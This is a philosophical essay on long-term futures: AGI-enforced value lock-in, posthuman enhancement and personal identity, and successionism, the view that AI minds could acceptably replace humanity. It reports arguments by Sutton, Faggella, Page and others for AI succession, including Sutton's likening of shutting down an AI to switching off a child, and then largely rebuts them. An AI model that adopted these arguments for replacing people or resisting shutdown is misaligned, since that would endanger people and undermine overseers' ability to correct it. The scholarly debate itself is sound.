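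Values can also change while the record of them stays perfect. The American constitution still contains most of its original words, but Americans now apply them to aircraft, telephones and the descendants of people its framers enslaved. A stored AGI would face the same difficulty. To judge a technology invented a million years after its training, the AGI would have to learn about that technology, and whoever taught it could influence its verdict. If it refused to learn, its rulings would become useless or absurd. The checks that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe might keep broad aims stable, such as who holds power, but they seem much less likely to preserve a detailed way of life.

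Distance would weaken central rule further. Light takes about four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. If a colony 50,000 light years from the capital rebelled, the news would take 50,000 years to arrive, and an order to stop would take another 50,000 to travel back. The rebels would have 100,000 years to prepare, about twenty times the length of recorded history.

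However, a ruler could send a copy of the governing AGI with every ship, so that each colony enforced the original goals without waiting for orders. Colonies that had already broken away would still be hard to reconquer. Distance therefore makes a galactic singleton less likely, but it could leave thousands of separate societies, each locked into its founders' choices. Distance would not hinder central control for a long time, because light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour and MacAskill thinks that people may stay mostly on Earth for thousands of years.

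These objections are strongest against lock-in that lasts for millions or trillions of years, which depends on technology that doesn't exist yet and conditions nobody can foresee. They are much weaker against a regime that lasts a thousand years. Ancient Egypt kept recognisably similar institutions for longer than that without computers. A thousand years of exclusion from power would also be effectively permanent for anyone with an ordinary human lifespan.

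### What could come back

Human extinction would permanently end human-centred history in all four senses, but it might not permanently end civilisation. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth died, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe.

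If people survived, they could lose their place as authors of history temporarily or permanently. They might regain it if the machines' rule broke down or the machines chose to return it, but a locked-in singleton could prevent both. If one generation instead locked in human rule by having machines enforce its constitution forever, later humans could not change it, and most of the authorship would belong to people long dead.

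Bostrom thinks a posthuman civilisation could fall back to a human condition. If it did, humans could become the subject of history again. Regaining power alone might not be enough, because humans could govern Earth again and still be a small part of history if trillions of other minds had spread across the galaxy in the meantime.

Interpretation is the easiest to recover if records survive. Knowledge of Egyptian hieroglyphs disappeared in late antiquity, and scholars learned to read them again in the 1820s. People who could not follow events during a transition might understand them centuries later, with better teachers or better minds. The loss would be permanent only if the records vanished or the events were beyond any human mind.

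Whether history remains centred on human good may depend most on early choices, because the rulers' goals would determine it directly. Later protests might not change the goals of a lasting regime that ignored people from the start. But a regime that began with human welfare among its goals might protect people for as long as it lasted, even if they never regained the power to demand protection.

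## Whether becoming posthuman could be good for a person

People might live through a transition by becoming posthuman themselves. If the change were good for them, the posthuman era could still be partly about people who had once been human, and serve their good. But a person who did not survive the change would not benefit from the better mind it produced, and one who did survive could still lose more than they gained.

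Bostrom makes the best-known case for becoming posthuman. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive today could become posthuman in some way that would be good for them. By a good life he means one that goes well for the person living it. He sets aside cost, danger and the effects on society. His claims are modest enough to be true even if many posthuman lives were wretched and some people would be better off staying as they are.

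### More of what people already want

Bostrom presents his case as a set of considerations, not a proof, but it can be laid out in six steps.

1. Within the human range, longer health, greater understanding and richer emotion usually make a life go better.
2. People who already have a lot of these things are best placed to judge them, and they generally want more.
3. There is no evident point at which more stops being better, and it would be a strange coincidence if that point were exactly the human maximum.
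4. Some increases far beyond the human maximum would therefore probably be good for whoever had them.
5. A person could gain them and remain the same person.
6. Becoming posthuman could therefore be good for that person.

The evidence that people want more than they have is strongest for health. In one survey Bostrom cites, only 27 percent of respondents said they wanted to live to 100 or beyond. Yet 64 percent said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol. He suspects that people answer the first question with whatever sounds proper and take the second more seriously. In another study, of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 percent would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health.

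On the value of understanding, Bostrom relies mostly on personal observation. He notes that gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. He guesses that this would hold even in lifelong solitary confinement, where talent would earn neither money nor praise. He admits that the gifted may have developed their talent because they were unusually keen to begin with, in which case their eagerness would be little evidence of the gift's value.

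### Would very large gains still be gains?

The third step is the weakest, because the benefits could stop somewhere beyond the human maximum. Bostrom is right that they are unlikely to stop at the maximum itself, since evolution did not set it according to what would make people happy.

Suppose each of ten improvements to a woman's mind adds 10 points to her well-being but makes it harder to share her life with the people she loves. That difficulty takes away 2 points for the first improvement, 4 for the second, and so on up to 20 for the tenth. The first four leave her better off, the fifth makes no difference, and each later one does harm. After all ten she is 10 points worse off than when she started, although someone who had tried only the first four would have recommended each one.

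Bostrom assumes that posthumans would live among other posthumans in a society suited to them. This would reduce the loss for people whose friends and families also chose to change.

A large gain in one ability can also interfere with others. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, who could recall long lists of words years after hearing them. Shereshevsky had trouble following stories, because each word called up vivid images, and trouble recognising faces, because he noticed how much they changed. Someone with a slightly better memory than average could not have predicted these problems from their own experience. Better designed enhancements might avoid such problems, but the benefits of small improvements are not enough to show that they would.

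Longer health is the change most safely called good for a person, because a healthy year at 150 could contain the same pleasures as one at 50. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearably boring. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, cites Richard Momeyer's reply that appetites such as hunger and sexual desire renew themselves, and that the world is too varied to exhaust. In any case, a life of 500 years is far from endless, and a person who tired of it could stop the life-extending treatment.

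### Agar's reply

Agar opposes only radical enhancement and accepts improvements up to or slightly beyond the human maximum. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he defends "species relativism", the view that experiences rightly valued by one species may have no value for another. On this view, a posthuman life could be good for posthumans without being good for us.

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar argues that we care about achievements we can imagine from the inside. Garry Kasparov's fans can read his notes on a game and follow his thinking, because he was once a beginner like them. Nobody can think like Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, so few people watch computers play each other. Agar expects similarly little interest in runners whose artificial blood cells would let them sprint for a quarter of an hour, and who would need a 262-mile marathon to challenge them.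 He grants that superhuman abilities could have useful results, but thinks people could get those results in other ways.

The academic John Danaher objects in *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, that this explains what interests people but does not show what is good for them. He also finds the superhuman marathon easy to imagine, since he can imagine running fast and running for a long time. Agar's examples are also weak because they mostly concern spectators, and a mathematician can have a wonderful life even if hardly anyone can follow her work. Agar himself allows that people who became superhuman might find their new abilities thrilling.

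His argument is stronger when it concerns attachments. Much of what makes a life good is particular, such as a person's own children or the garden they have half finished, and someone who outgrew these would lose something that better children or a better garden could not replace. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, calls this general attitude "evaluative conservatism", which gives some preference to the values in our present way of life even when a change promises significant benefits. Such a preference is reasonable, but people who emigrate or change careers also give up things they love, and are not always wrong to do so.

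Human values do not always favour staying human. Blackford points out that people in many societies may resent the limits of their bodies, and that a wish to escape those limits could itself be a human value.

### One person in ten steps

Whether a person benefits from enhancement depends on whether the same person is still there afterwards. The psychological view of identity holds that memories, intentions, beliefs and traits link a person's earlier and later stages. Derek Parfit distinguished *connectedness*, which consists of direct links such as remembering a particular day, from *continuity*, which requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of 80 who remembers nothing of being four is still continuous with that child if she remembers being 40, at 40 she remembered being 15, at 15 she remembered being six, and at six she remembered being four.

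Imagine Maria, a history teacher of 45 who plays the violin and is happily married. Over two centuries she goes through ten changes.

| Step | What changes | Does Maria benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A treatment stops her ageing | Yes |
| 2 | Her memory becomes as good as it was at 20 | Yes |
| 3 | She can concentrate as well as the best living scholars | Yes, and she finally writes her book |
| 4 | She hears music as the greatest composers did | Yes, though she can no longer bear some of her favourite records |
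| 5 | She passes 150 in full health | Yes, though she has outlived friends who refused treatment |
| 6 | She reasons better than any human ever has | Probably, though teaching now bores her |
| 7 | She gains emotions that no human has felt | She cannot tell beforehand, but is glad afterwards |
| 8 | She begins to think in a language that unenhanced people cannot learn | Partly, but her unenhanced husband can no longer follow her thoughts |
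| 9 | Electronic parts gradually replace her brain | Yes, if her mental life continues and the parts last longer |
| 10 | She deletes old attachments that distract her | The later Maria is glad, but the teacher of 45 would have been horrified |

If each step preserves 90 percent of the remaining links to the original Maria, 53 percent are left after six steps, 48 percent after seven and 35 percent after ten. Each stage is still strongly connected to the one before, so Maria survives all ten by the test of continuity. The ninth step is the most disputed because, like uploading, it raises the question of whether the result is the same person or a copy.

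If connectedness is what matters, the teacher has less and less reason to care about the later Maria as she cares about herself. The bioethicist Walter Glannon used this idea to argue that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because memories and plans could not extend over so long a time. Bostrom answers that adults hardly remember being small children and small children make no plans for adulthood, yet nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up. Better memory could also preserve connectedness.

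Agar doubts that memory would be enough. *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) explains his view that people reconstruct their past each time they remember it, using their current mental abilities. A much altered mind might therefore reconstruct a human childhood badly. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Truly Human Enhancement*, calls this speculative and suggests that enhancement might just as well strengthen personal memories. Nobody has evidence either way for minds so different from ours.

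The percentages also count all links equally, though forgetting a bus timetable matters far less than ceasing to love one's husband. Bostrom's own conditions for preserving identity are more useful. He says the case is strongest if the changes are gradual and freely chosen, add abilities without removing old ones, leave memories, basic desires and relationships largely in place, and make sense as part of the person's life story. Maria's first seven steps could meet these conditions. The eighth strains her marriage, and the tenth clearly violates the conditions, even though it affects her abilities less than the sixth.

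### Choosing without knowing what it is like

Maria must decide on her seventh step without knowing what the new emotions are like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could learn only by having it and changes what they care about. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) opens with Dracula offering to make you a vampire. His followers all say the choice is easy and of course you should accept.

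The usual advice for choosing rationally is to estimate how good each outcome would be and weight it by its probability. Maria cannot do this by imagining the outcome, because she lacks the emotions it involves. Praise from people who have already changed is weak evidence, like praise for a drug that makes its users love it. And if she expects her values to change, she must decide whether to use her present values or her later ones. Paul suggests that people in this position can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

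Blackford replies that people make transformative choices all the time, for instance when they have children or join the army. Anyone who wants to become a doctor knows some doctors and expects to adopt some of their priorities. But the first person to undergo radical enhancement would have no such examples, so Blackford compares undergoing it to a risky adventure. He recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, with a chance to reassess after each.

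This would reveal many dangers early, but the person taking stock would be changing too. Suppose at every stage Maria approves of any change up to three steps ahead and rejects anything further. She will then agree to each step and reach the tenth, which she would have rejected at every stage before the seventh. She could protect herself by writing down at 45 what she never wants to lose, and by asking friends who have not changed to hold her to it. Changes she could undo would help even more. If people who had returned to ordinary human life usually chose to be enhanced again, their choice would be better evidence than the enthusiasm of those who had never gone back.

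### Equal dignity and higher status

Maria's choices could also affect everyone else. Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a human essence that remains when we ignore differences such as race, wealth and intelligence. He called it "Factor X" and feared that biotechnology would alter it, and that enhanced people might then claim greater rights than the rest. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answers that humans and posthumans could both have dignity. That is coherent, but Fukuyama's fear is partly about power, and a principle of equal dignity protects people only while those with power respect it.

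In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas raised a different objection, about parents who choose their children's genes. A child can argue with her parents about piano lessons, but if they selected her genome to make her a pianist, she has no way to contest that choice as she grows up. Habermas thought she might not see herself as the sole author of her life or as the equal of those who designed her. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, since she would presumably consent to that.

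No child chooses her genes, and genes for musical talent do not force anyone to play. But Habermas was concerned with the relationship between designer and designed, which does not exist when chance decides a child's genes. His objection does not apply to Maria, who chooses for herself, though it would apply to her children if she chose for them.

Allen Buchanan examined whether enhancement could create beings who deserved more moral consideration than persons do, and thought it very doubtful. On the view he discussed, anyone who can reason about what to do and answer for their actions is a person, and being better at these things does not bring higher status, so a brilliant judge and a muddled juror have the same basic rights. Buchanan treated personhood as a threshold, so a greatly enhanced person would have the same moral status as any other person.

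In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) replies that there may be further thresholds of moral status. A language school places students with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough still moves up to the advanced one. Buchanan asked for a description of the higher status. Agar answers that we could not be expected to describe it if it depended on a mental ability we lack, though he accepts that we would also fail to describe it if it did not exist. He concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating beings with this status, since their needs would take precedence over ours. If a fire trapped a person and a "post-person" and only one could be saved, rescuers would have to choose the post-person.

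Agar shows that higher moral status is possible, but gives little reason to believe in it. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also finds Buchanan's response inadequate, but offers another defence of enhancement. A false belief in higher status could do as much harm as a true one. European nobles had no greater moral worth than peasants, but for centuries the law treated them as if they did.

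### What would be left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks how people could live well once technology had solved their practical problems. If machines did every job, people could still fill their days with hobbies, exercise and raising children. But many of these activities have a practical purpose, which better technology could remove. For example, a drug might give the benefits of exercise, and a robot might be a more patient parent.

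Bostrom thinks a great deal would remain. People could enjoy pleasure and beauty, and do things for their own sake. They could create purposes by setting goals that only their own effort would satisfy, as golfers do when they refuse to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes would also come from other people. For example, a machine could not provide a dinner that a friend wanted them to cook themselves.

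Susan Wolf's 2010 account of meaning suggests one answer to Bostrom. Wolf holds that a life gains meaning from loving engagement with worthwhile things, not merely from feeling fulfilled. Friendship and art could still give life meaning in a solved world, but an invented goal would not do so just because someone enjoyed pursuing it. Some valuable kinds of engagement would disappear. A surgeon operating in a perfect simulation may use all her skill, but she does not save anyone's life.

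Becoming posthuman would not necessarily restore the sense of being needed, because machines might outperform enhanced people too. Enhanced people could instead change their desires so that they no longer missed it. Some writers object that such complete control over one's own beliefs, moods and desires, known as "hyperagency", would destroy the conditions for a meaningful life. Danaher, in *Hyperagency and the Good Life*, examines several versions of this objection and finds them weak. People who could change a desire would not have to, and they could choose to keep caring about something difficult. But someone who removed every unsatisfied desire would be content whatever happened, so their contentment would no longer be evidence that their life was going well.

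### Conditions for keeping history human-centred

Humans could remain the subject of history if the posthumans who led it had once been human, or had grown up among people who had, and still cared about the lives they came from. The number of people who could take part would also matter, because if only one person in a thousand became posthuman, history might soon be mostly about them. Bronstein points out that people too poor to afford malaria treatment would have no real choice about enhancement. Access would therefore have to be wide, and people who refused enhancement would need to be able to talk to the enhanced and live alongside them.

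For human good to remain the measure, people would have to benefit by standards they could accept before they changed, not only by standards they acquired through the change. They would also have to be free to refuse. If every employer required step six, Maria could legally refuse it, but not in practice. People who stayed as they were would need the same basic rights as everyone else, and enough power to defend those rights if the enhanced came to believe that their own lives mattered more.

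## Whether replacement by other minds could be acceptable

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to take humanity's place, even if those minds, unlike enhanced people, had never been human. Some successionists deny that this would be extinction in any sense that matters, so their case depends partly on what "extinction" means.

### Three ways for humanity to end

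*Homo sapiens* could disappear in different ways, and few people would think them equally bad. A virus might kill everyone and leave nothing intelligent behind. Machines might outlive the last people and go on building a civilisation. Or people might alter themselves over many generations, with nobody dying early, until no one belonged to the species.

The philosopher Émile Torres named such differences in the book *Human Extinction* (2023). *Terminal* extinction means that humanity disappears forever, whether or not machines succeed it. *Final* extinction means that humanity disappears forever and leaves no successors, as with the virus. *Phyletic* extinction happens when one species evolves into another. In *normative* extinction, humanity's successors survive but lack something that made humanity worth continuing, such as consciousness.

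Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, also separates Going Extinct from Being Extinct. A nuclear war would be a terrible way to go extinct. If the last generation chose to have no children and died peacefully in old age, the process might harm no one, and anyone who still objected would be objecting to a world without people. Some philosophers think extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, while others think the absence of all later generations is a further loss, perhaps a much greater one. A successionist can agree with the second group about the virus and still deny that there is any such loss when machines carry on.

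Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers also use the word "humanity" in many ways, with no clear agreement about what it means. People who all oppose "extinction" can therefore disagree about which futures are acceptable, depending on what they want to protect.

| What someone wants to protect | Dying out with no heirs | Dying out with machine heirs | Changing into something else |
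|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Bad if it kills them | Bad if it kills them | Acceptable if they choose it |
| *Homo sapiens* | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Happy minds of any kind | Bad | Acceptable if the heirs are conscious and happy | Acceptable if the new beings are happy |
| Human memories and projects | Bad | Depends on what the heirs take up | Acceptable if the new beings still care about them |

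### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligent machines to children. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 essay in which he looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that people already pass on much of what matters through culture instead of genes, and that machines could carry it further than bodies can. People would enjoy the machines' labour for a while and then fade away like aged parents.

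This argument works only if inheritance is possible without shared genes, which is easy to accept because adopted children are full heirs. The machines must also have inherited something we care about. If they kept our engineering but discarded our music, friendships and quarrels, it would be odd to take a parent's pride in them.

Moravec's comparison of intelligent machines to children gives us a reason to be glad of heirs if humanity comes to a natural end, but no reason to bring that end forward. Children usually outlive their parents because the parents grow old, not because the children cause their deaths. If a grown son moved into his healthy parents' house and put them out on the street, his talents would not console them.

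### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession will happen.

1. No government or other body speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
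2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton argued in four steps that power will pass to AI or to people augmented by AI. The fourth step, that the most intelligent beings eventually gain power, is doubtful, because the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Even if all four steps are true, they do not show that succession would be acceptable, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually does not excuse murder.

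Sutton has other reasons for welcoming succession. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says biological extinction is not the point, because our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he said nothing is sacred about human DNA. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, he would accept replacement if humans were holding the universe back. That last position requires a standard for judging a universe better or worse regardless of who lives in it, and evidence that humans are holding it back.

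He also asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a misbehaving child. Most parents would be horrified, but they do restrain a child who attacks a sister, and the police may use force against an adult child who threatens other people's lives. If AI systems deserve to be treated like children, they should be protected from casual destruction, but that would not entitle them to wipe out humanity.

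### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts the interview series *The Trajectory*, wants people to ask which successor would deserve to take over. He calls a posthuman intelligence a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main criteria are that it must be conscious and that it must have "autopoiesis", by which he means the ability to keep evolving and generating new kinds of experience by itself.

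At a New York symposium described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and experience forms of value we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

The torch comparison assumes that people matter only as carriers of something else. A person who dies loses her life, however many other minds flourish afterwards, whereas a torch loses nothing when it goes out. Faggella's test also requires people to know, before they hand anything over, whether a successor has passed it. By his own criteria, racing to build powerful AI that nobody understands would be a mistake, because it could easily produce an unworthy successor.

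### The argument from numbers

Classical utilitarians judge an outcome by its total well-being, regardless of whose it is. Machines might need fewer resources than people, multiply faster and be easier to keep happy. If so, the resources that support one person could support many contented machines, and replacing people would raise the total.

*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026), which opposes this reasoning, compares a billion people living joyful lives with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If each person has a well-being of 100 and each AI has 1, the AIs have a thousand times as much in total. This is a machine version of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives would be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Successionists need not accept that machines' lives would be so poor, and their case would be stronger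 if each AI were as happy as the happiest person.

The argument from numbers assumes that creating a happy mind is as good as giving the same amount of happiness to someone who already exists. Many philosophers deny this, since a mind that is never created isn't deprived of anything. The argument also assumes that the machines need what people use. But Earth receives so little of the Sun's output that, even if the machines all ran on sunlight, removing everyone from Earth would add less than a billionth to their supply. The argument therefore supports creating happy machines much more strongly than it supports getting rid of people.

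Not every successionist wants to maximise a total, and some might instead want a particular kind of mind to replace us. In a comment under *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, one reader gives the example of replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model from 2024. The same reader imagines a wonderful new forest that would be worth having somewhere, but not in place of every forest on Earth, because variety has value. By that reasoning, one should add new kinds of mind and keep the human kind.

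### Would anyone be there?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a civilisation that was richer and more complex than any on Earth but had no conscious members, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Its machines could trade, build cities and prove theorems, but if well-being requires consciousness, nothing would be good or bad for any of them, however many there were.

Theories of consciousness differ on whether machines could be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a computer running the right program could be conscious. Integrated information theory ties it to a system's physical organisation and implies that ordinary digital computers have almost none, whatever they run. Other theorists connect it with bodies that must keep themselves alive. A perfect emulation of a human brain would be conscious under functionalism,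 but might have little or no consciousness under the other two views.

Conversation with an AI system can't settle whether it is conscious, because it has learned from the writing of conscious people and can describe pain or delight whether or not it feels anything. The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed testing a machine that had never encountered human talk about consciousness, to see whether it came up with the idea on its own. Failure would not prove much, however, since a cat is probably conscious without having a theory of consciousness.

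The cosmologist Martin Rees thinks our duty to make way for machines depends on whether they are conscious. The title of The Trajectory's interview with him includes the words "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Consciousness may well be necessary for a worthy successor, but it is not sufficient. A conscious machine could be miserable, which would be worse than a machine with no consciousness. Nor does a being's consciousness alone oblige us to give up our place to it, just as we do not normally have to give our homes to our neighbours.

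The utilitarian argument for replacement can hold even if it is doubtful that the machines would be conscious. Suppose that a human future is worth 1, a future of happy conscious machines is worth 10 and a future of empty machines is worth nothing. With a 50 percent chance that the machines are happy and conscious, replacing people has an expected value of 5. Any chance above 10 percent would favour replacement.

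But this assumes that people must choose now or never. If they wait until they know whether the machines are conscious, they can choose the better future in either case, which raises the expected value to half of 10 plus half of 1, or 5.5. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point, because space will stay habitable for so long. A successionist who cares about total value should therefore be especially willing to wait.

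The possibility of suffering strengthens the case for waiting. If there were a 30 percent chance that the machines would be happy (worth 10), a 20 percent chance that they would be miserable (worth minus 10), and a 50 percent chance that they would feel nothing (worth 0), the expected value of immediate replacement would fall to 1, no better than keeping people.

Machines that destroyed us might also fail to last. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* points out that destroying humanity does not require the abilities needed to flourish afterwards. For decades people have been able to destroy civilisation with nuclear weapons, which nobody regards as good successors to humanity. Similarly, an AI that could design a deadly virus might be unable to keep power stations running for a thousand years, in which case humanity would have died out without leaving a lasting successor.

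### Williams and the human prejudice

Google's co-founder Larry Page thought that if successors could be conscious, happy and durable, preferring people would be mere prejudice. According to Vox, he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for objecting to the idea that digital minds should take over. The term, which Peter Singer made famous, implies that favouring one's own species is like favouring one's own race.

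Bernard Williams answered the charge that favouring humans is a prejudice in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argued that the universe has no point of view from which humans are either important or unimportant. In his view, when we rescue someone because they are human, we act on a concern that belongs to human life, and we neither claim nor need to show that humans matter most to the universe.

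Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted aliens who knew our history well and understood that our part of the universe would not improve unless they removed us. If we had a chance to resist, he thought, the only question would be "Which side are you on?" A human who helped the aliens would be a kind of collaborator, even if the aliens' calculations were correct.

Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts when they want loyalty instead of reasons. White South Africans who opposed apartheid were asked much the same thing. If belonging to a group justified taking its side whatever it did, it would justify far too much. Singer also thinks we can take an impartial view of everyone's interests, even if the universe has no point of view.

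In *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings* (2009), Julian Savulescu considered superior beings and denied that species membership alone justifies giving someone greater moral weight. If a being can think, suffer and care about its future as a person can, we owe it consideration even if it has no human ancestors. This is hard to deny, since few people would think it acceptable to torture a visitor from another planet merely because of where they came from.

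That conclusion does not extend to the aliens' plan. We can accept that their lives matter as much as ours, or even that their world would be better than ours, and still refuse to let them remove us. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander writes that something about human replacement still bothers him even if the successors are provably conscious, exist as individuals and care about art and philosophy. Species loyalty might explain that reaction, but so might an objection to driving anyone from their home.

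People also disagree about whose standards should apply to the future. Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, holds that value is "always value to someone". An essay from Forethought defends AIs that pursue what is objectively good, even if the result looks alien to us. It argues that human values will change greatly in any case. Our descendants will certainly disagree with us, but older generations can argue with younger ones as their values change, which would be impossible if machines had already replaced those younger generations. The essay also argues that what is really valuable may be what we ourselves would want after ideal reflection, but this helps only if the AIs have correctly worked out what we would want.

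### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason to keep humanity that does not depend on humans being better than anything else. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argued that we should not treat valuable things as mere containers of value, and that they deserve some protection even when something better could replace them. His example was All Souls College, Oxford, whose members might reasonably refuse changes that would make it slightly better but no longer the college they loved.

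Applied to humanity, this reasoning resembles the "evaluative conservatism" that Davies discusses in the case of personal enhancement, but it concerns the loss of the whole species. It defeats the claim that any gain in value, however small, would justify replacement, though Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh the loss. If conscious machines came to exist and had value, the same reasoning would also count against deleting them to make room for better people.

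Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), argues that the value we find in our lives depends on there being people after us. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile and the last generation is growing old. No one dies early in the second case, but Scheffler still expects many people to lose heart. A cancer researcher would have little reason to begin work that needs fifty years, and a novelist might wonder whom she was writing for. He concludes that in some ways the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own.

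Whether machines could take the place of future people depends on the project. They could finish a mathematician's proof, and perhaps care about it more than most people do, but they would not need a cure for breast cancer. A Welsh poet who hoped that children would still speak the language in two centuries might get little comfort from a machine that spoke it perfectly but had no children to teach. So Scheffler's argument gives us a strong interest in having heirs who care about what we care about, and for many projects those heirs would have to live much as we do.

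People may be more resilient than Scheffler expects. Astronomers have long known that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and hardly anyone gives up medicine because of it. Scheffler's argument applies only if the end is near enough to affect how people feel, as a transition within a lifetime would be.

### Eigenism

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, tries to express the value of such connections in a formula. Eigenism (from the German *eigen*, "own") treats identity as a pattern of information that other beings can carry in part. For an agent or community, the value of an outcome is S = Σ c × w, where w is how well each being is doing and c is how much of the agent's or community's pattern that being carries, from 0 to 1. The formula gives egoism if c is 1 for yourself and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism if c is 1 for every sentient being. Hendrycks thinks reasonable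 concern lies between the two and is highest for those who share our memories, relationships and projects.

When many beings carry the same piece of the pattern, each gets an equal share of the credit for it, so common knowledge counts for little. A husband and wife each get half the credit for a memory that only they share, but almost none for knowing the rules of arithmetic.

Suppose a billion people each have a well-being of 100. Half of their community's pattern is general knowledge, which AIs also have, and the other half is private memories and relationships, which AIs lack. One can then compare four worlds.

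| World | Total well-being (trillions) | Eigenist score |
|---|---|---|
| The people alone | 0.1 | 100 |
| The people and 100 trillion AIs with a well-being of 1 | 100.1 | 50.5 |
| Only those AIs | 100 | 0.5 |
| Only AIs, each with a well-being of 1,000 | 100,000 | 500 |

Replacing the people with barely contented AIs raises the utilitarian total but lowers the eigenist score from 100 to 0.5. Hendrycks's formula blocks the machine version of the Repugnant Conclusion because the shares of the pattern can never add up to more than one, which makes the score a weighted average rather than a total.

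This has two awkward results. Adding a hundred trillion contented AIs halves the score, even though every person is as well off as before and the AIs are glad to exist. The score can also still favour replacing everyone with sufficiently happy AIs. In the last row, the AIs carry only half the pattern but are ten times as happy, so they score five times as much as the people. Hendrycks could reply that truly alien machines would carry far less than half. With 1 percent of the pattern, the same AIs would score only 10. But AI that had learned from most of what people have written might carry much of the pattern.

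Hendrycks also uses the theory to argue that AIs should join human society gradually, through roles and lasting relationships, before anyone gives them much autonomy. An AI that shared a long history with particular people would have its own reasons to protect them. That might help keep people safe, but a theory that protects people only through their connections would offer little to a lonely man whom no one remembers, who needs a right not to be killed whatever his share of the pattern.

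### Consent without superiority

People often defend the claim that humans matter more than other minds together with the claim that nobody may displace humans without their consent. The second claim can be true even if the first is false.

A family of six might be much happier in a house than the elderly couple who own it. Even though there are more people in the family and their interests count just as much, they may not throw the couple out. The couple need not prove that they are better people or make better use of the rooms. Likewise, a successionist could refute every form of speciesism and still have no argument for displacing people against their will.

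Suppose we reverse Williams's story, so that human explorers find a planet of rather unhappy beings and could build a more joyful civilisation by removing them. Most of us would still think that the inhabitants had every right to resist, and that an explorer who helped them was no traitor. If so, Williams's original story may trouble us more because of the removal itself than because of any special loyalty to humans.

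The rights of people now alive rule out replacement by killing, forced sterilisation or taking away what they need to live. If everybody freely decided not to have children and left the world to machines, nobody would have violated anyone's rights, though Cohen and Scheffler would still see a loss. But billions of people are very unlikely to agree on this, and a majority could not consent on behalf of a couple who wanted a child, because its authority to set taxes or choose leaders does not extend to giving away another person's life.

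Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, objected to Page and Sutton on similar grounds. He told Jacobin that they were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he personally thought taking that risk on behalf of everybody else should be a crime.

Requiring consent would protect conscious machines too. Once they existed and had plans of their own, people could not delete them for convenience. Humans would therefore have to decide whether to create such minds before any existed, while only those already living had a claim to the world.

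### The dispute of 2026

Successionism reached a wide audience in May 2026 with Samuel's Vox article, which described Faggella's September 2025 symposium. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. One researcher from a major AI company said over drinks that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Samuel called successionism increasingly influential, and argued that its opponents needed a humanism with criteria for which changes to the species are desirable, rather than one that rules out all change. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström later published an essay about those who welcome humanity's end.

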